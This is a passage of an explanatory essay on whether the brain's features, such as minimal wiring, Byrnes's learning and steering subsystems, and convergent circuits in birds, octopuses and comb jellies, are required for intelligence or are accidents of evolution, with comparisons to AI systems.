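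Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007), in *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, looked for optimal parts within the worm's imperfectly wired nervous system. The links from neurons to muscles and sense organs make up only 15 per cent of the connections, yet minimising the wiring for these alone predicts the main features of how neurons group into ganglia and gather in the head. A second method found a near-optimal subnetwork containing 84 per cent of the neurons, with an average position error of 5.4 per cent. The first result is more persuasive because anatomy defines its set of connections in advance, whereas the second method searches for neurons that fit.

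### Does the cortex have the shortest wiring?

Published results for mammals seem to contradict each other. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) reports that the real arrangement of cortical areas minimises the volume of the axons between them. In *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (2002), Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues drew three random samples of 100 billion layouts for 39 areas of cat cortex, and none beat the real one. They scored each layout by how often connected areas failed to touch, because they could not measure the axons. Kaiser and Hilgetag, however, found that rearranging 95 areas of macaque cortex could save 32 per cent of the wiring.

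Much of the conflict comes from how the studies search for better layouts. The cortex's layout is far better than a random one but measurably short of the best. Thirty-nine areas have about 10⁴⁶ possible layouts, so even if only one in 100 billion beats the real one, about 10³⁵ are better. Cherniak and colleagues report that a simple program which improved layouts step by step quickly found better ones. Kaiser and Hilgetag saw the same pattern in the macaque. Every random reshuffle they tried lengthened the wiring by at least 14 per cent, because it moved nearly all the areas at once. But when they tried swapping every pair of areas, one pair at a time, 29 per cent of the swaps shortened the wiring.

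### Can more constraints rescue the theory?

When a brain falls short of a predicted optimum, defenders of this view can always propose another constraint under which the brain would be optimal. Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists for this habit. A new constraint is worth adding only if it explains the shortfall or predicts something else.

Cherniak and colleagues had an explanation for the layouts that scored better than the real one. They had data on only 39 of the cat's 57 areas, and the best layout for a whole system may require worse layouts for some of its parts. They therefore predicted that larger sets of areas should rank better among the alternatives than smaller ones. They found this trend in their data, and it vanished when they scrambled the areas. Kaiser and Hilgetag's macaque results seem to show the opposite trend. A group of 11 areas at the front of the cortex was optimally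 placed, but rearranging 18 areas there could save 10 per cent of the wire, and rearranging the whole set of 95 could save 32 per cent. The two teams used different measures, so the macaque results don't clearly refute the prediction.

Kaiser and Hilgetag favour another constraint, the number of steps a signal must take from one area to another. Each extra step adds delay and another chance of losing the signal. When they rewired the networks using only the shortest possible connections, they saved up to 90 per cent of the wire, but signals needed more steps. This is a good explanation of why brains have long connections. It can't explain the 32 per cent, because the rearranged cortex kept every connection and so had the same number of steps. Short paths are also easy to get. On a scale where 0 is the shortest possible average path and 1 the longest, networks with random connections scored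 between 0.01 and 0.02. Still, a brain has to balance short paths against saving wire, and *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* likewise finds that saving wire is not the only constraint on the worm's connections.

Differences in size between areas explain part of the shortfall, because a large area can't swap places with a small one without pushing its neighbours aside. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, the possible saving fell from 32 to 12.5 per cent.

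History may explain some of the rest. Cisek and Hayden object to treating evolution as a search for the best solution to a problem the researcher has defined. Selection can favour only variations that are possible, and successful ones tend to add stages at the end of development, duplicate a system whose copies then specialise, or drop a whole sequence of steps. Evolution may therefore have no workable route to a better layout. They also cite work showing that lampreys and mammals share a basic brain plan, although their lineages separated about half a billion years ago. Like the inverted retina, this plan may have lasted because it was hard to change, not because it was good.

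Chklovskii and Koulakov accept that inheritance and chance affect the brain, and they say they are not trying to prove that its wiring is optimal. They assume it is optimal, work out what follows, and treat a failed prediction as a sign that some other factor matters. They dislike appeals to historical accident because these tend to end the inquiry. The approach seems sensible, but a working assumption that brains are optimal is weaker than a finding that they are.

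They do insist that small savings in wire matter. If a new blood vessel forces axons to take a detour, the axons must also become thicker to deliver their signals on time. The extra thickness obstructs other axons, which lengthen and thicken in turn. They calculate that mammalian cortex is close to the point where this process would never stop, so even 10 per cent more wire could be a serious problem. Their argument concerns the dense local wiring of grey matter, whereas Kaiser and Hilgetag measured long connections between areas, where there may be more room for extra wire.

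### Best for a brain, optional for a computer

The task may not require the features the defenders discuss, even if each one is the best available to an organ with 20 watts, slow neurons, a skull around it and a genome too small to specify each connection. "Optimal" means best among the designs that satisfy certain limits. Without one of those limits, a different design may be best, or many designs may do equally well.

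Chklovskii and Koulakov use the scrambled cortex to show that the need to limit wiring explains the brain's maps. But the scrambled circuit computes the same thing as the original, so the example also shows that seeing does not require a map. In a trained network, a unit's position in a layer is only a number in a list, so a programmer can renumber the units, carry their connections along, and get identical outputs.

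Simulations can roughly test how brains would evolve without an energy limit, which nobody can do with animals. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved small neural networks that controlled agents foraging on a grid. The agents learned by reward which colours marked food and which marked poison, and in some versions the colours changed with up to four "seasons". In half of the experiments, every agent used the same amount of energy per step. In the other half, energy use rose in proportion to network size. After 400 generations, the networks whose energy use depended on size were smaller in all four environments. Their agents foraged about as well, so the task evidently did not need larger networks.

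The team also measured how well each network balanced specialised clusters against communication across the whole network. This balance increased with fitness, but it looked like a by-product of network size rather than a requirement for good foraging. When the team assigned fitness at random, networks of a given size mostly showed the same range of values. Growth may itself have been partly built into the simulation, since mutations could add units but not directly delete them. In this one small simulation, an energy limit produced economy, which fits the optimality view, while structure accumulated for no purpose, which fits the accident view.

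The simulated networks had no memory, the seasons always came in the same order, and twenty runs per condition could be too few to detect a modest difference in performance. The paper warns against generalising far from such a simple world.

Whether an AI needs the brain's solution depends first on whether its hardware faces the brain's problem.

| Feature of brains | Limit that favours it | Does a data centre face the limit? |
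|---|---|---|
| Connected parts lie close together | Long connections cost space, energy and time | Yes, in its chips and cables |
| Few neurons are active at once | Each signal costs energy | Yes, with a far larger budget |
| Responses match the common inputs | A cell has few distinguishable levels | Yes, when it stores numbers coarsely |
| Many thin axons, with myelin on fast routes | Ions carry signals slowly | No |
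| The whole organ is compact | It must fit a skull and pass through a birth canal | No |
| Simple growth rules and experience set the wiring | The genome is small | No, since developers can copy every weight |

Engineers facing the same limits have reached some of the same solutions. In *Placement and routing optimization in the brain* (2006), Chen and Chklovskii used chip-design tools to predict the positions of the worm's neurons with reasonable accuracy. QLoRA, a 2023 method from Tim Dettmers and colleagues, compresses a language model's weights to four bits each. It spaces the available values so that each represents about the same number of weights, and Laughlin's fly uses its voltage range on the same principle.

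Even when brains and AI systems share a limit, it can make a feature useful without making it necessary, and how useful depends on how scarce the limited resource is. Many large language models save computation by using only a fraction of their weights for each fragment of text, which resembles the brain's sparse activity. Others use all their weights every time and can still write, translate and program. They need more energy to run, but a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, as much as five million human brains, can supply far more than any animal could.

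## The view that a general learning system is steered by inherited drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a large part that has to learn everything it does and a small part that works from birth. Arguments over whether the brain is well or badly designed tend to overlook this division and treat the brain as one organ with one kind of history. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of a series of posts on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume starts out producing signals that are helpful no more often than random ones would be. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the head, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the striatum and amygdala, deeper structures involved in choosing actions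 and in fear.

The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It supplies the reflexes an animal needs before it has learned anything, and the brain's reward function, which makes food pleasant to a hungry animal and injury unpleasant. Adam Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, and he defends Byrnes's model in an essay for Asterisk magazine.

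The division resembles MacLean's discredited picture of a new brain added on top of a reptile one, but Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts and that both have become more elaborate since.

### What it means to learn from scratch

A system that learns from scratch can still have built-in structure. A language model begins training with random weights, but its developers have already chosen how its layers connect and what rule will change the weights. Byrnes thinks genes similarly give the cortex its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. He would even allow 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 patches of cortex, but he rules out a patch that produces useful behaviour before it has learned anything.

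Not everything an animal learns has to come from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a brainstem circuit that judges how good a song sounds, but no instructions for singing. The bird could find the right song by trial and error. It would have learned the song, though most people would call it innate.

Parts of the Steering Subsystem change with experience too. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won several fights. Byrnes compares this circuit to a counter that stores perhaps one number, whereas a learning system may adjust millions.

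On this view, much of the intricate detail in an adult's cortex comes from learning, and the learning rules behind it could be fairly simple. The inherited complexity lies mostly in the Steering Subsystem and varies with an animal's way of life. Marblestone suggests that beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. This fits Kokotajlo's suggestion that much of the brain's complexity serves to point it at the right goals.

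A system that learns by reward needs something to score its results, so the task may require some kind of steering. That doesn't imply that it requires specific drives such as hunger or an interest in acorns. However, Byrnes expects any brain-like learner to need curiosity, at least early on, because nothing else would make it explore before it has learned anything.

### How a fear of spiders could form

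Linden treated the brain's two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in the midbrain, as a sign of clumsy design. Byrnes says he would deliberately give an AI two. A mouse has a midbrain circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead and makes it run, which is the right response to a hawk. Genes could not have wired this response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and it is impossible to predict which neurons will represent a hawk.

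The same problem arises whenever something learned has to trigger an inherited reaction. A person who is told that a spider is behind them tenses up at once, although their brainstem has no concept of a spider and has not detected one. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains how this could happen.

1. A circuit in or near the superior colliculus, the visual centre of the midbrain, responds to a crude pattern such as a small blob that skitters. It also responds to centipedes, and it misses a spider that sits still.
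2. The circuit triggers arousal, including a faster heartbeat, and turns the eyes and head towards the movement. It also forces attention onto what the eyes are seeing, so that the cortex drops whatever the person was daydreaming about and represents the spider.
3. A small group of neurons, probably in the amygdala or a nearby part of the striatum, receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. Its output is a prediction of the arousal signal a fraction of a second ahead. If the arousal turns out stronger than predicted, the connections from the cortical neurons that were active at the time grow stronger.
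4. Later, the word "spider" activates some of the same cortical neurons. The predictor responds, and the brainstem, which has no evidence of its own either way, produces the arousal that the predictor forecast.
5. A separate predictor forecasts how good or bad the outcome of a thought will be. Inherited circuits combine this forecast with their own information, such as pain or hunger, into an overall score. Thoughts that score well persist and can lead to action, while bad ones give way to others. The idea of reaching into a dark corner might give way to the idea of fetching a torch.

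A simplified learning rule shows why attention matters in the second step. Let *x*ᵢ be the activity of cortical neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢ the strength of its connection to the predictor. The prediction *p* is the sum of all the products *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. If the arousal that follows is *r*, each connection changes by

Δ*w*ᵢ = *η* *x*ᵢ (*r* − *p*),

where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose that a single neuron represents spiders, that its activity and the arousal both equal 1, that *η* is 0.5 and that the connection starts at zero. Over three encounters the prediction rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A silent neuron has *x* = 0, so its connection stays as it was. If the person had gone on daydreaming about a pop singer, the neurons that represent the singer would have been active instead, and the singer would have become frightening. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by redirecting attention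 first, and by keeping *η* close to zero while a person is imagining things and not looking at them.

The loop can also explain how a fear ends. As long as the brainstem produces whatever arousal is predicted, the prediction always comes true, so the predictors have no error to learn from. Byrnes cites a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly stopped and never came back. In Byrnes's reading, an inherited circuit eventually shut the arousal down regardless of the prediction, and the resulting error retrained the predictors. The story fits this model, but it would also fit most theories in which people learn that a frightening thing is safe.

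Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid". He is somewhat less sure about the role of attention, and he considers his accounts of particular social instincts speculative. A full version of the model would need hundreds or thousands of predictors, each trained by its own signal from the Steering Subsystem.

Some evidence from animals suggests that brains have many separate training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and these send signals to different compartments of the fly's main centre for learned associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the song the bird has memorised from a tutor, or strays further from it. These error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone takes this as evidence that a brain can compute rewards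 from what it has learned, as the model requires. He says that nobody has fully worked out the biology, and that testing the model would probably take several years and some very large brain-mapping projects.

### Is the cortex a general learner?

The cortex looks broadly similar all over, although its areas handle tasks as different as vision, movement and language. According to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, every area runs more or less the same algorithm. Byrnes thinks this could plausibly be true only if the areas learn their different jobs from different inputs and training signals, much as engineers can train one type of neural network to produce text, images or robot movements.

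The cortex is only approximately uniform. Most areas have three to six layers of varying thickness, and one widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 distinguishable areas. Byrnes compares these differences to different settings of a single algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex gradually changes into six-layered cortex, which would be odd if the two worked on unrelated principles. Areas with similar anatomy can still have important differences in their fine wiring, so the argument is suggestive at best.

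Experiments on ferrets provide more direct evidence. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology operated on newborn ferrets so that axons from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes sound to the cortex. The auditory cortex therefore developed with input from the eyes. Many of its neurons came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, and they formed a map of those angles, though a less orderly one than in normal visual cortex.

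The group then tested whether such ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, they showed the light only to the normal side. When they later showed it to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. Early input evidently strongly influences what a patch of sensory cortex does. The untidy map may mean that some inherited auditory structure remained, or just that the new input was abnormal. The experiments also don't show whether areas for planning or language are as interchangeable.

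If the cortex has to learn everything, it should contribute little to what newborns do. Byrnes cites a 2023 review in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph conclude that the cortex does not control an infant's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually gains control over the first year and beyond. He warns that evidence about infant behavior is hard to interpret. Infants stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating when they do it in response to an adult, though two respected books report newborn imitation as fact. Behavior seen at three months may also be learned, because an infant has by then been awake for about four million seconds.

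Byrnes's most distinctive argument concerns the cerebellum, where some 50 billion neurons called granule cells mix incoming signals in a vast number of combinations. He thinks each cell receives a random selection of nearby signals. In fruit flies, the corresponding cells have different connections even in genetically identical animals, but he has less direct evidence for vertebrates. If the mixing is random, later circuits can't inherit connections suited to it, so they have to learn to use it. But a comment on *The short-term predictor*, another post in the series, mentions that even in the fly, output neurons in the learning centre also receive signals that seem to bypass the random mixing. These signals could carry some inherited knowledge.

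Marblestone also cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem hold a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types. One would expect this if a learning system can repeat a generic structure many times while a steering system needs many special circuits. But the hypothalamus also regulates many bodily functions, so almost any theory would predict variety there. The paper's finding that the much larger cortex has comparatively few types is more informative.

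### How much wiring can a genome specify?

Linden pointed out that human genes cannot specify every connection in the brain, and a rough calculation shows how far short they fall. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the human genome as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and so holds at most two bits, which makes 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. A comment on *The heritability of human values* puts the number of synapses in the brain at about 100 trillion. With a hundred billion neurons to choose from, it takes about 37 bits to record which neuron a synapse leads to. A complete list would need

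10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or nearly 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even one bit per synapse, to record whether it was strong or weak, would fill more than 15,000 genomes. The worm *C. elegans* faces no such limit. Its 302 neurons have roughly 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would take about 60,000 bits, and its genome of 100 million base pairs could hold that list more than 3,000 times over.

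The calculation rules out a list of connections but not a rule for making them. An instruction to connect each cell to its nearest neighbours of a certain type takes very little information to specify and could place trillions of synapses.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Byrnes. He argues that the brain's wiring has to pass through a "genomic bottleneck" in compressed form, which produces a highly structured brain that learns very fast. In his view, most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and doesn't come from clever learning algorithms. Byrnes objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex might differ from the brainstem. If the behaviour Zador has in mind comes mainly from the brainstem, both could be largely right, but they would still disagree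 about whether the cortex starts with compressed knowledge or only with a layout and rules for learning.

Simulations show that a small genome can pass on useful circuits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, an outer loop representing evolution adjusts a small genome, and an inner loop representing learning adjusts the network built from it. The bottleneck favoured simple circuit patterns that the network could reuse. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network generated the weights of larger ones. The larger networks performed as well as directly trained networks on both test tasks, although their weights were far more compressible. The genome's small size alone is therefore poor evidence that the cortex starts out random.

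### Objections to the division

Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the mind contains many innate, specialised modules, and they would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Many behaviours do appear without practice. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists mice that react to looming shapes, hatchling turtles that head for the sea, and humans who recognise face-like objects in the womb. Byrnes can attribute such behaviour to the brainstem, as he does with the mice. To refute him, someone would have to find useful behaviour that the cortex controls and the animal has had no chance to learn.

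That is a demanding test, because learning can begin before birth. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and could give the visual cortex patterns to learn from. Byrnes would count a cortex that organised itself this way as learning from scratch, though a critic could reasonably call the result innate. His claim specifies the cortex's initial state but leaves a lot of room for inherited influence on how it develops.

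A different objection applies to any theory that gives each inherited behaviour its own circuit. Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, review evidence that brains use the same parts for many purposes. This is true even of the worm *C. elegans*. A well-fed worm relies almost entirely on one type of sensory neuron, called ASH, to avoid the smell of octanol. After an hour without food, it also relies on two other types. The ASH neurons also help worms gather in groups, depending on how the worm's gene variant affects their connection to another pair of cells.

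Anderson and Finlay also report that the sizes of brain parts rise and fall together across species. After accounting for this, only a few percentage points of the variation are left that a species' special abilities could explain. This supports Byrnes's view insofar as it counts against a cortex full of separately evolved modules, but it fits less well with a Steering Subsystem made of separate special-purpose circuits. His model can still hold if circuits are shared, as long as their behaviour is inherited, but sharing might make it harder for an engineer to find one drive in the hypothalamus and copy it in isolation.

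The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), criticizes the language used to describe such theories. Byrnes compares the genome to source code, and Marblestone writes of rules that evolution "hand-coded". Brette argues that a program is a set of instructions written to achieve a goal, whereas natural selection acts on random and mostly nonspecific changes, such as one that makes the whole brain bigger. Genes specify proteins and constrain growth, but they contain no map of the brain or its synaptic weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) likewise describes the human genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

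Byrnes can accept most of this. He already assumes that the genome contains no synaptic weights, and development can reliably produce a circuit that makes a mouse run from a hawk without anyone having programmed it. Brette's other point is harder for him to accept. In a model, researchers decide which quantities count as adjustable weights and can set them however they like, but in a brain the synapses are part of the activity and change only in certain ways. Brette observes that a cat cannot program itself to play chess. The cortex may therefore be a less general learner than the comparison with artificial networks suggests, and changing an animal's reward signals might not be enough to teach it an arbitrary skill.

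### Can genes reach a learned idea?

Spiders are an easy case because they usually match a crude visual pattern. Turner (2022) considers harder cases, such as death, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. People learn the idea of death, and it probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain. Turner infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening, and he says the same of thoughts about family, status, or being cheated. Genes can still use sensory signals, because the cells that carry those signals are in predictable places.

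Turner doubts that an inherited circuit could find everyone's concept of a person by looking in roughly the same position relative to the visual areas. The cortex of someone born blind develops a very different arrangement, so the circuit would miss the concept, yet blind people still care about others. Turner put the chance that genes can access several such concepts at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3.

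One critic replied that evolution solved this problem long ago with rough proxies. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always its mother, and its brain then learns to recognise her in particular. When the mother is missing, the chick may attach itself to a human or even a glider, as one would expect if the inherited part were so crude. Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope accept that imprinting works like this. Turner says it doesn't refute his argument, because the chick's circuit relies on things it can sense directly, and he can't think of a similar proxy for being cheated.

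Another critic argued that the body links thoughts to inherited systems. Animals had inherited systems for hunger, danger and mating long before they had a large cortex, and the cortex learned partly by predicting the bodily states those systems produce. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, for example, triggers the chemistry of fear. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed this and that genes may have more access to concepts than he had supposed, but he still wanted evidence that they reach abstract ones.

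The disagreement is partly about the word "directly". In Byrnes's account of the fear of spiders, genes don't have to locate the concept of a spider in the brain, because learning connects it to an inherited signal. The same mechanism should work for any idea that is regularly active when some innate detector responds. Social feelings are harder to explain this way. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed of a mistake made in front of a scientist one admires, even though no inherited circuit could represent a scientist. Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people feed a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that roughly means "thinking of a person". In his account, a drive to feel liked builds on this signal.

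Some evidence supports the lower levels of this proposal. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, in which Byrnes describes his 2026 revision, notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that drive parenting and sociability, and others that drive aggression. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. These results make an inherited basis for wanting company quite likely. How that desire could lead to a sense of justice is still mostly conjecture.

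## What features that evolved more than once show

Comparing animals that evolved intelligence separately helps show how much of the brain is accident. Mammals alone can't settle the question, because they all inherited the same basic brain plan. If separate lineages arrived at the same solution, which biologists call convergence, the task probably favours it. If they succeeded with different structures, the task doesn't require any one of them.

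Differences between lineages are stronger evidence than similarities, because a single counterexample refutes a requirement, while agreement only makes one more likely. As an invented example, suppose a lineage could evolve some ability with either of two designs, and had an even chance of arriving at each. Three independent lineages would then all arrive at design A one time in eight. But if all three had inherited genes that made design A easier to build, so that each had an 80 per cent chance of arriving at it, they would all do so about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and their agreement would be very weak evidence that the ability requires design A.

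Shared genes of this kind are common. Octopus and human eyes evolved separately, for example, but versions of the same gene, Pax6, help start the growth of both. Shared materials cause a similar problem. Jellyfish, flies and humans all sleep, for instance, but that may only be because neurons need it. Independent cases are also very few, since only a handful of lineages have evolved large brains and flexible behaviour.

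### Birds without a six-layered cortex

Ravens plan ahead, crows use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes. Birds do this without a neocortex, the six-layered sheet of neurons that makes up most of a mammal's cortex. Their neurons form dense clusters instead. Anatomists long assumed that advanced thinking needed a neocortex, and a century ago they took these clusters as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex.

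In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted tests that other researchers had used on chimpanzees, orangutans and small children. They gave the tests to eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age, though one bird soon stopped taking part. The young ravens did about as well as adult apes on tests of quantity, cause and effect, and social skills, but not on the spatial tests. The sample was small, and the people who tested the birds had also raised them. Some tasks also measured only a simple forerunner of an ability. For instance, following a person's gaze counted towards "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know or want.

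Part of the explanation is that birds pack their neurons tightly. *Bird brains* describes cell counts by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found about twice as many neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds as in primate brains of similar size. Flight probably favoured light brains with small neurons. But the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares birds with 10-gram brains to chimpanzees with 400-gram brains. If the number of neurons in primates is proportional to brain mass, such a bird has about a twentieth as many neurons as the chimpanzee. Either the tests don't require the abilities that the chimpanzee's extra neurons provide, or the number of neurons matters less than one might think.

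Birds also divide their neurons differently from mammals. The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, and in mammals most of it becomes cortex. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, songbirds have 0.98, and mammals have 0.26.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

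In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten traced connections in the brains of pigeons and other birds and found a circuit much like one in the mammalian neocortex. Some neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay for the senses, some combine these signals, and some send the results out of the pallium. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuit had evolved separately in birds and mammals, because the bird version is in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, which grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex does.

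Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues marked newly formed cells in chick embryos at several ages to see when each part of the circuit develops. The neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first in the chick's ridge, but not in the mouse's cortex. In geckos, one circuit forms in the mouse's order and another in the chick's. The excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, also use different sets of genes in chicks and mice, while the inhibitory neurons, which restrain other neurons, are very similar. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged.

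This conclusion assumes that inherited circuits continue to develop in the same way as species evolve. The same dating method supports this assumption for the cerebellum, whose neurons form in nearly the same order in birds, reptiles and mammals. But development can change while the adult structure stays the same, and some biologists prefer to judge common descent by the genes that mature cells use.

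The other two papers are more compatible with inheritance from a common ancestor. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, reports that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, as well as the excitatory neurons around the hippocampus, but that the excitatory types elsewhere in the pallium have diverged. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, by Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues, compares the stretches of DNA that control which genes each cell type uses. Neurons in the mesopallium, one part of the bird pallium, were most like those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex.

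Experts disagree about whether the papers support Puelles or Karten. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, Güntürkün thought the results fitted Karten's view better, and Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on two of the studies, said that both were right. If the circuit evolved twice, it's a fairly good candidate for something that processing the senses requires, at least in a vertebrate brain. Its presence in both birds and mammals is much weaker evidence of that if they inherited it from a common ancestor.

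The six layers are a different matter, since ravens manage without them whoever is right about the circuit. It would be too strong to say that birds have no layers at all, because *NSF Workshop Report* cites evidence of layers and columns in the parts of the bird pallium that handle the senses. But *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* discusses mutant mice, called reeler mice, whose cortical neurons end up in the wrong layers and still work surprisingly well. Ravens can't show whether language needs a neocortex, but language models do, because they have no cortex of any kind. (The "layers" of an artificial network are successive steps of processing, not sheets of cells.)

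### Tool-using fish and octopuses

Some wrasses, a family of reef fish, carry shellfish in their jaws to a rock and slam them against it until they open. A few in captivity have broken up large food pellets in the same way, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be a fixed routine. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) compared the brains of 11 species of fish. The forebrain region that contains the pallium made up 24 per cent of brain mass in wrasses and 15 per cent in the others, but its share of the brain's cells was not significantly larger in wrasses. Much of the extra mass came from thick bundles of fibres between the pallium and the inferior lobe, which is on the underside of the brain and is absent in land vertebrates.

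This suggests that tool use doesn't need the bird or mammal arrangement, but the link to the inferior lobe is uncertain. Cichlids have the same bundles, though nobody has seen them use tools, and the lobe's function is largely unknown.

The common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so octopuses are a more independent case. They solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and escape from tanks. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts about 300 million of an octopus's 500 million neurons in its arms, and *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* puts about 350 million there. The central brain has only 45 to 50 million. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, so a lot of the processing has to happen locally.

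The octopus shows that flexible behaviour doesn't require most of an animal's neurons to sit in one central brain. Its central brain still learns, and chooses and starts actions, but the arms work out the details of the movement. The octopus's body may require this arrangement, because eight soft arms that can bend anywhere would be hard to control from a distance.

Octopuses and mammals also store memories in partly similar ways. In both, heavy use of certain synapses strengthens them for a long time, a process called long-term potentiation. The best-known form in mammals depends on the NMDA receptor. The octopus's version works without that receptor and relies on nitric oxide to keep the synapse strong. Lasting changes in connections are therefore more likely to be necessary for memory than any of the molecules that produce them.

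### Did neurons evolve twice?

Octopuses, insects and vertebrates have different brains, but they all inherited neurons from a common ancestor. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, jellyfish almost certainly share this inheritance. The main candidates for having evolved neurons separately are comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs.

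Whether neurons evolved once or twice depends largely on whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first from the rest of the animals. Sponges have no neurons. If they branched off first, neurons could have evolved just once, after the split. If comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or the ancestor of all animals had them and sponges lost them.

Studies since 2008 have gone back and forth between the two trees, according to a timeline in Scientific American. A 2023 study of which genes lie close together on chromosomes supported putting comb jellies first, according to Nautilus' *Fierce Debate About Earth’s First Animal Heats Up*. In November 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis that put sponges first, but the journal retracted it in February 2026. The two scientists had reported errors in it themselves, including unequal numbers of sponges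 and comb jellies in the dataset, which biased a score, according to Science's *Retraction of Research Article* (2026). The retraction removes a recent argument for sponges but doesn't prove that comb jellies came first.

According to Nautilus' *Evolution May Be Drunk, But It's Serious About Making Brains* (2014), the neurobiologist Leonid Moroz and colleagues found that comb jellies' nervous systems don't use most of the genes and proteins that other animals' nervous systems rely on, and that comb jellies appear to have no serotonin or dopamine. More recently, *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* reconstructed 1,011 cells in a comb jelly's gravity organ, where some neurons have fused into a continuous net. These differences fit a separate origin for the comb jelly nervous system, but half a billion years of separate evolution could also have produced them.

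If neurons did evolve twice, long cells that pass chemical signals are probably a good way for a body made of cells to coordinate itself quickly, as the biologist Andreas Hejnol argues. Hejnol also asks how else an intelligent being could work, and artificial networks are already one answer.

### Wide layers and teaching signals

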